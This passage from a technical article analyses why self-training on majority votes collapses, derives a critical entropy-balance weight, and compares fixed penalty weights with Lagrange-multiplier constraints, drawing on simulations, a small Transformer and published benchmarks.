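The growth is temporary, because each question's own sharpening eventually carries it out of the range. That takes time proportional to N, while the shift grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. Dividing the two rates and integrating shows that the shift grows by a factor of e^(c²NG), where G = ln(0.096/F(a)) and 0.096 is the value of F at the edge of the range. Collapse follows if the shift becomes large enough to flip the questions on the losing side, which gives a critical number of questions

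N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (c²G)

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance. In Ding's simulations, the numerator was about 2.6. With c = 0.1 and initial probabilities of 0.62 for the favoured answers, G is 0.51 and the formula gives about 510 questions. The simulated threshold was 536.

| What changes | From | To | Critical number of questions in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling strength | 0.28 | 0.035 | Rises from 60 to 5,750 |
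| Initial probability of the favoured answer | 0.54 | 0.75 | Rises from 189 to 8,740 |
| Questions per batch | 8 | 128 | Rises from 355 to 765 |
| Samples per question | 3 | 16 | Rises from about 540 to 1,557 |

When every favoured answer started above 0.79, no question switched to a different favoured answer in any simulation. The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with experiments on language models by He and colleagues, who found that collapse happened sooner with larger groups of samples.

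Shared parameters can also protect a model from collapse. If sharpening the model's answer to one question makes it more confident in the answers it already favours on the others, every question leaves the unstable range faster. The theory predicts that when this second coupling is strong enough, no number of questions causes collapse. Simulations with up to 32,768 questions matched this prediction.

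### The critical balance weight

Ding's remedy is to add β times the entropy of the average answer to the training objective, using natural logarithms. The required weight β comes from comparing two forces on the common shift w:

1. Near an even split, the slope of the entropy is about −4 times the distance of the average answer from 1/2.
2. A shift of w in every logit moves each probability by about p(1 − p)w, so the average answer also moves by p(1 − p)w. The product p(1 − p) is the same for both halves of the questions.
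3. The balance term passes back to each logit through another factor of p(1 − p), which makes its average push −4β[p(1 − p)]²w.
4. Voting pushes the other way with F′(a)w. The shift shrinks if β is greater than F′(a)/(4[p(1 − p)]²).
5. Substituting the slope of F, the critical weight is [1/2 − 6(p − 1/2)²]/[4p(1 − p)].

At p = 1/2 the critical weight is 1/2. It falls to 0.44 at p = 0.62 and to 0.31 at p = 0.7, so any β above 1/2 damps the shift at every level of confidence. While the answers are evenly split, the balance term has no effect, and each question sharpens as before.

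The bound of 1/2 applies to three samples and unscaled rewards. Repeating the calculation for five samples gives 3/4. Keeping three samples but standardizing the rewards within each group multiplies F by √2 and raises the bound to about 0.71.

Researchers usually find such weights by trial and error, but Hwang and Hwang derived one for a different bonus, which favours rare answers to the same question. Suppose seven of eight samples agree and one differs. The majority answer has a reward of 1, and the bonus gives the rare answer an advantage of ln 7 times the bonus's weight. The rare answer therefore scores higher when the weight exceeds 1/ln 7, or about 0.51. In training on 128 maths problems, the measured threshold lay between 0.45 and 0.6.

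Their bonus discourages confidence on each question, and its effects on accuracy were mixed. At a weight of 0.6, it raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32 samples from 56.1% to 71.0%, but lowered the accuracy of single samples from 48.1% to 36.5%. Hwang and Hwang also prove that, for a question trained by itself, a term that treats all answers alike can't change which answer the model gives most often, so it can't correct a wrong majority.

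### The balance bonus in simulation and in a small network

In Ding's simulations, the initially favoured answer was correct on 80% of the questions. Runs that collapsed ended at 50% accuracy. With β at 0.5 or more, no run collapsed with up to 8,192 questions, and accuracy stayed at 78% when the initial probabilities were 0.62. With β at 0.25, runs collapsed with 8,192 questions but not with 512.

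Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. There were no ties, so the true answers were split evenly between yes and no. After brief training with labels, the network was 82% accurate. It then continued training on its own majority votes. Ding counted a run as collapsed if more than three quarters of the answers ended up the same.

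Without the bonus, seven of eight runs collapsed. Two of eight collapsed with β at 0.25, and none of 24 did with β at 0.5, 1 or 2. These results matched the predicted threshold, but accuracy still fell to about 50%. The network's answers were confident and evenly split, and they matched no simple feature of the digits more than 58% of the time.

The simulation has only one shared direction, but a real network has many. One direction might raise the answers to questions 1 and 3 in the earlier example while lowering those to questions 2 and 4. The average stays at 1/2, so the balance term doesn't oppose this change, which can grow in the same way as a push towards "yes". In the Transformer, the strongest direction of this kind was about a third as strong as the push that moved all answers together, but more than 50 times as strong as the typical effect of a question's update on its own answer.

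Changing the network's design blocked the shared push more directly. An *antisymmetric* version processes the digits twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracts the second output from the first, so anything that raises both outputs equally cancels out. None of its 168 runs collapsed, with up to 2,048 questions. When Ding added a shared bias at least as strong as a question's effect on itself, 335 of 336 runs collapsed, which is good evidence that the shared push makes the network converge on one answer.

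The antisymmetric design acts as a built-in coherence rule. Swapping the halves turns each question into its negation, and the subtraction forces the two probabilities to add up to 1. Unlike the balance bonus, the rule requires no assumption about how many training questions have the answer "yes".

Ding also tried to predict collapse from measurements of each network before its training on votes began. The main method ran the simulation with the network's measured couplings and initial answers. It correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse for 71% of the 154 combinations of network, settings and training-set size, compared with 73% for always predicting collapse. The method was better at ranking runs by risk, giving a run that collapsed a higher risk than one that did not about 87% of the time.

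The theory's errors were 43 missed collapses and one false alarm. For one confident network, it predicted essentially no growth of the common push, but 17 of the network's 42 runs collapsed. One cause of the missed collapses is that couplings change during training. In one antisymmetric network with a weak added bias, the protective coupling, measured relative to each question's separate effect on itself, fell from 0.42 to 0.07 during the first pass through the data. The couplings of the ordinary networks changed much less, so their missed collapses must have other causes.

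Ding did not test the theory or the bonus on a pretrained language model, but Ye and colleagues tested another way of weakening the common push in such models. They still reward agreement but block the gradient on the tokens of the final answer, so training can't directly make a popular answer more likely. Training remained stable, and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3% across nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for the best checkpoint from ordinary voting and 43.9% for training on true answers. The method also replaces the all-or-nothing vote with a graded reward and adds comparisons between pairs of responses, so the blocked gradient may account for only part of the gain.

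## Choosing the weights: fixed penalties and constraints

Ding derived the weight for the balance bonus from theory, but this is rarely possible. Developers usually have to choose the weights, and without labels they have little evidence about which choice is good. Some researchers therefore set a limit, such as a maximum amount of incoherence, and adjust the weight during training to meet it.

### How developers set fixed weights

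Equal weights are a common default, and contrast-consistent search uses them, but what counts as equal depends on the units. Measuring entropy in bits instead of natural units multiplies every value by 1.44, so λ = 1 in bits is the same as λ = 1.44 in natural units. For the probe that must give a statement and its negation the same probability (p = q), the best answer jumps from 1/2 to certainty at exactly this weight.

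Warm-up schedules, such as those used for pseudo-labels and the weak-to-strong confidence loss, raise a weight gradually from zero, but someone still has to choose the final weight.

The most reliable way to choose a weight is a sweep, training with several values and comparing the resulting models' accuracy on labelled data. In the sweep by Arazo and colleagues, the gap between the best and worst λ was so large that even a small labelled set would reveal it. Smaller differences require far more labels. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) uses a standard bound, under which the accuracy measured on n labels is within d of the true accuracy with probability greater than 1 − 2e^(−2nd²). For 95% confidence, a margin of 5 percentage points requires about 740 labels, and a margin of 1 point about 18,400.

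The same paper found that a validation set a tenth the size of the training set was too small to distinguish between semi-supervised methods. *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023) argues that tuning on validation sets of realistic size is viable. Both can be right, since a few hundred labels are enough to reject a collapsed model but not to rank two good ones.

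### Keeping the run with the lowest loss

When there are no labels, keeping the run with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did for contrast-consistent search, can weed out runs in which the optimizer got stuck. This method can't be used to choose λ, because λ is part of the loss. For the p = q probe with the squared minimum, the lowest possible loss is λ/(4 + λ), which is 0.2 at λ = 1 and 0.02 at λ = 0.1, so keeping the lowest loss would always mean choosing the smallest λ tried.

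With λ fixed, the rule still can't detect wrong answers, because all consistent sets of answers tie for the lowest loss. In practice, training runs differ in how close they get to certainty. Suppose one probe tracks truth and gives credences of 0.95 and 0.05, while another tracks an irrelevant word and gives 0.99 and 0.01. Both are coherent, so their losses differ only in the confidence term, which is 0.0025 for the first and 0.0001 for the second. The rule therefore selects the probe that tracks the irrelevant word.

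A low loss could still be a useful sign if confident models tend to be right. The best evidence comes from *domain adaptation*, in which a classifier trained on labelled images of one kind, such as product photographs, is adapted to unlabelled images of another kind, such as drawings. Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, ran six adaptation methods on 21 such changes, with ten settings for each method. They then used different rules to choose among the resulting models and checked the choices against hidden labels.

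| Rule for choosing the model | Average accuracy on the new images |
|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the new images, using their labels | 69.9% |
| Best match between predictions and clusters in the network's features | 66.3% |
| Highest accuracy on the original labelled images | 65.6% |
| Highest mutual information between inputs and answers | 64.5% |
| No adaptation | 63.5% |
| Lowest entropy | 62.1% |

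Choosing by entropy was worse than not adapting at all. Mutual information, which adds a balance term to entropy, did somewhat better.

Entropy failed much more badly when Ericsson and colleagues used it to choose settings for Tent, which itself minimizes entropy. On Office-Home, a collection of object images in four styles, this rule selected a collapsed model with 2.4% accuracy, even though the candidates included the unadapted network, with 57.0%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, where Tent works well, the rule selected a model with 83.2% accuracy, close to the 84.8% possible when using labels to choose.

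Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) found a similar result in a larger comparison, *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They saved a million snapshots of models during training, from ten methods with 100 settings each. Even with the best selection rule for each method, choosing a snapshot without labels for the new images lowered accuracy by an average of 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points compared with choosing with labels. In some cases, this made adaptation worse than leaving the model alone. On one task, models with roughly the same entropy had accuracies from 40% to 70%.

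Combining several criteria may help. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) ranks each setting by seven criteria on unlabelled images and picks the one with the best average rank. This guards against a flaw in one criterion, but not against an error that none of the seven detects. For test-time adaptation, Cygert and Sójka (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, found that rules that used no labels worked reasonably well in most cases, but the only consistently good rules used either a few labelled test images or the original training data.

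### Replacing the weight with a limit

In constrained training, the developer sets the largest acceptable coherence loss, ε, rather than deciding how much weight to give confidence relative to coherence. Training then minimizes the confidence loss F while keeping the coherence loss C at or below ε.

The usual method relies on a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight that changes during training. Let κ be the weight on the coherence loss, as in Dragonevskiy's experiment. A given κ has the same effect as a confidence weight of λ = 1/κ, because multiplying a whole objective by a constant doesn't move its lowest point. Training alternates between two steps:

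1. Adjust the model to lower F + κ(C − ε).
2. Update the multiplier: κ ← max(0, κ + η(C − ε)), where η is a step size.

The multiplier rises when the model exceeds the limit and falls when the model is below it. If η = 0, the multiplier never changes, which gives a fixed penalty.

For the p = q probe with the squared minimum, setting ε = 0.04 lets p + q differ from 1 by up to 0.2. If step 1 always finds the best answer, η is 1 and κ starts at 0, the probe first answers 0 to everything, so C = 1. The first update raises κ to 0.96, and the best answer becomes 0.397. Further updates bring κ towards 1 and the answer towards 0.4. A fixed weight of λ = 1 gives the same result, but the developer would have had to know that weight in advance.

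### The argument for constraints

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable, partly because tuning the penalty weight can take many training runs. When they trained a network that had to switch off at least half of its connections, finding a suitable weight took seven full runs. A method with a multiplier can meet such a target in one run, although each constrained run took about 2% to 5% longer than a penalized one in their timing tests.

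In another test, a simple classifier had to give class 0 an average probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 20 numbers as fixed weights and as step sizes for the multiplier. None of the weights came within a percentage point of 70%. A weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next one, 2.15, gave 75%. With the multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes hit the target. The researchers acknowledge that a finer sweep might well find a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15, and the multiplier settled at 1.83. The test therefore shows only that the step size can be chosen less precisely than a weight.

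Sometimes no penalty weight gives the solution to the constrained problem. For example, suppose we want to minimize cos x while keeping sin x at or below ε, for x between 0 and π/2. If ε is 0.5, the solution is x = π/6. But for every penalty weight, the sum of cos x and the weighted sin x is concave, so its minimum is at 0 or π/2. The p = q probe with entropy has the same problem.

They also argue that constraints make developers more accountable. Lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning, whereas raising a limit openly relaxes the requirement. This is a good argument for coherence limits in particular, because anyone can check whether a model's answers to a question and its negation add up to within 0.2 of 1. A weight of λ = 1 doesn't specify any property of the model that could be checked.

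Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit preferences that a developer is willing to trade away. Coherence is plausibly a requirement rather than a preference, because no correct set of answers violates it. Confidence is harder to justify as a requirement, since the right credence in a fair coin landing heads is 1/2.

Ramirez and colleagues also discuss practical objections to constraints. Multipliers can oscillate, especially when each update uses a small batch of examples, and the remedies add settings that need tuning. A model can also meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data, although penalties offer no better guarantee. If the model can't meet the limit at all, the multiplier keeps growing. Ramirez and colleagues regard this as a useful warning, but the developer can't tell from it which limit the model could meet.

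### Why a multiplier can swing between extremes

For any κ, the lowest value of F + κ(C − ε) is a lower bound on the constrained optimum of F, because C − ε is never positive within the limit. The *duality gap* is the distance between that optimum and the highest of these bounds. For the p = q probe with the squared minimum and ε = 0.04, the optimum and the highest bound are both 0.16, so there is no gap.

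With entropy as the confidence term, the best answer within the limit is still p = 0.4, or equally 0.6, with an entropy of 0.673. But the highest bound is 0.665, at κ = 0.693. This gap looks negligible, yet the plain method never settles on 0.4:

1. When κ is below 0.693, the lowest point of the objective is at certainty, where C = 1. That is far above the limit, so κ rises.
2. When κ is above 0.693, the lowest point is at p = 1/2, where C = 0. That is below the limit, so κ falls.
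3. With η = 0.1, an update at certainty raises κ by 0.096, while an update at 1/2 lowers it by only 0.004. The probe therefore spends about 24 updates at 1/2 for every one at certainty.

The gap is much larger in the cosine example with ε = 0.5, where the optimum is 0.866 and the highest bound is 0.5. Ramirez and colleagues report that the plain method either oscillated on this problem or got stuck at one end.

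The *augmented Lagrangian* adds (ρ/2)(C − ε)² to the objective, with ρ > 0. The effective weight on coherence is then κ + ρ(C − ε), which changes immediately with the current violation, before κ has built up. The table shows the objective for the entropy probe at κ = 0.507, the value that makes the objective's slope zero at p = 0.4.

| p | C | Plain objective | With the added term, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
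| 0.5 | 0 | 0.673 | 0.674 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.672 | 0.679 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.663 | 0.714 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.629 | 0.809 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.487 | 0.947 |

In the plain objective, p = 0.4 lies on a very slight hump, so gradient descent moves away from it. Here, the added term turns the hump into the lowest point for any ρ above about 0.4. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) gives the same explanation of why the added term stabilizes training in general.

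Ramirez and colleagues used a related method that damps the multiplier by making it depend on the current violation as well as past ones. It solved the cosine problem correctly at every limit they tried. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) proves that this method is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method when training takes one gradient step per multiplier update, but the equivalence isn't guaranteed in other cases.

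Neither method prevents the probe from mixing different answers across questions. If the limit applies to the average of C, the probe can answer 1/2 on 96% of questions and 0 on the other 4%. Its average coherence loss is then exactly 0.04 and its average entropy is 0.665, which beats answering 0.4 throughout. This mixture meets the limit, so the added term doesn't penalize it. To rule it out, the developer would need a separate limit for each question, and normally a separate multiplier too.

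### Logical rules as constraints

In *A Primal-Dual Formulation for Deep Learning with Constraints*, Nandwani, Pathak and colleagues (2019) used multipliers to train language-processing networks to obey logical rules. They also trained the networks on labels, so the multipliers balanced the rules against the labels, not against a confidence term.

They give two ways of turning a rule into a formula. For "if A then B", with credences a in A and b in B, the first measures the violation as max(0, a − b), which is zero for every coherent pair. The second measures it as min(a, 1 − b), which is zero only if the network is certain that A is false or that B is true. The second formula therefore adds pressure towards certainty, much as semantic loss does.

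Each rule has one multiplier, which acts on the sum of its violations over all examples. Requiring this sum to be zero is the same as requiring every violation to be zero, because violations are never negative. With a limit above zero, a few examples could have large violations as long as the others had small ones. Training starts with all multipliers at zero, then updates them less and less often relative to the network.

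In one task, the network had to assign types to people, places and things mentioned in text, subject to rules such as "nothing is both a library and a camera". With 5% of the training data, the constraints reduced violations from 22,715 to 25 and raised the average precision score from 68.6% to 80.1%. The results were weaker on a task that required identifying who did what to whom in a sentence. With 1% of the data, violations fell only from 14,857 to 9,406, so a multiplier does not guarantee that a network will meet the limit.

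On the first task, Nandwani and colleagues also tried fixed weights. The best one did about as well as the learned multipliers but took an extensive search to find, so the multipliers reduced the searching needed but did not improve the final model. The fixed method scored highest when they set its weight to the average of the learned multipliers.

A version of the uninformative answer also appeared in a third task, finding names in text. Networks trained on little data labelled most words "Other", which satisfied the rules trivially, so imposing the rules on these networks' predictions left few violations. More labelled data moved the networks away from that answer, but an objective without labels would have to rely on its confidence term to do so.

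Researchers disagreed about whether multipliers were worth using. In *Constrained Deep Networks*, Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019) cited earlier work on image segmentation and human poses in which simple penalties had outperformed multipliers. They also criticized Nandwani and colleagues' method because its multipliers can only rise. Multipliers would also only rise with any coherence loss C and a limit ε of zero, since C − ε is then never negative. A small positive ε avoids this. Kervadec and colleagues replaced the multipliers with a logarithmic penalty and reported more accurate and more stable training on segmentation tasks.

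### A working example: the entropy target in soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic is a reinforcement learning algorithm, used mainly for robots, that rewards a policy for acting randomly as well as for succeeding. Its first version gave this randomness, measured as entropy, a fixed weight called the temperature, which needed tuning for each task. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) replaced the fixed weight with a constraint, so that the policy maximizes reward while keeping average entropy at or above a target. The temperature became a multiplier that rises when entropy is too low and falls when it is too high.

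Haarnoja and colleagues set the target entropy to minus the number of dimensions in which the robot can act, for example −6 for a simulated running robot. (Entropy can be negative for continuous quantities such as joint movements.) With this one rule, the algorithm worked well on all the simulated tasks they tried. They limited the average entropy rather than the entropy in each situation because a robot should explore more when it is unclear which action is best.

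This success doesn't carry over directly to confidence terms, which need an upper limit on entropy rather than a lower one. Because entropy is concave, any mixture of two distributions that meet a lower limit also meets it. This makes the problem convex in the action probabilities, which Haarnoja and colleagues use to show that there is no duality gap. An upper limit lacks this property, because mixing two distributions that are each certain of a different answer produces one that is uncertain.

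Unlike a model trained only on its own consistency, the robot also gets a reward from its environment, so a bad target shows up as poor performance.

### Limiting incoherence or limiting entropy

A developer who wants both coherence and confidence can put the limit on either one. The first option is to minimize entropy while limiting incoherence. If a model can give any combination of answers, this limit doesn't stop it from becoming certain when it should be uncertain, because certainty about any world has C = 0 and meets every limit. The multiplier then falls to zero, leaving only the entropy term. The limit matters only for models that can't be both certain and coherent, such as the p = q probe.

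A very tight limit on coherence loss can even rule out hedging. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 disturbs each logit, a model whose credence would be 1/2 without the noise has an expected coherence loss of about 0.031, by Hess and Levine's approximation. To meet a limit of 0.01, its noise-free credence would have to be above about 0.83 or below about 0.17.

The second option is to limit entropy while minimizing incoherence, preferably with an anchor. This can preserve honest uncertainty only if the limit is high enough. Suppose half the questions justify a credence of 0.9 in the more likely answer and the other half are fair coin tosses. Honest answers then have an average entropy of 0.73 bits. The table shows the best answers with a squared anchor to the honest credences.

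| Limit on entropy | Credence where 0.9 is justified | Credence where 0.5 is justified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 bits on average | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 bits on average | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 bits on every question | 0.9 | 0.89 or 0.11 |

The first limit changes nothing. Under the second, 10% of the certain answers are false, so 5% of all answers are confident errors. The third doesn't change the well-supported answers but forces the model to favor one outcome on coin tosses. A limit on the average is therefore safer than one on every question, for much the same reason Haarnoja and colleagues give. Without an anchor, though, the model could meet any of these limits with coherent but wrong answers.

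Of the two options, only limiting entropy can preserve justified uncertainty in a flexible model, but an entropy limit is harder to set than an incoherence limit. Developers can measure a model's incoherence without labels and set the limit below that value. To set an entropy limit, they would need to know how much uncertainty the evidence justifies. The model's own entropy indicates this only if the model is calibrated, and checking calibration requires labels.

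Constrained training does not reveal when a limit is wrong. In a test by Ramirez and colleagues, the constraint required the classifier to assign 70% of points to class 0, although only half belonged there. The multiplier settled smoothly at 1.83, but accuracy was 84.25%, down from 99.75% without the constraint. A reader can question a 70% limit more easily than a penalty weight of 1.83, but needs labels to show that the correct figure was 50%.
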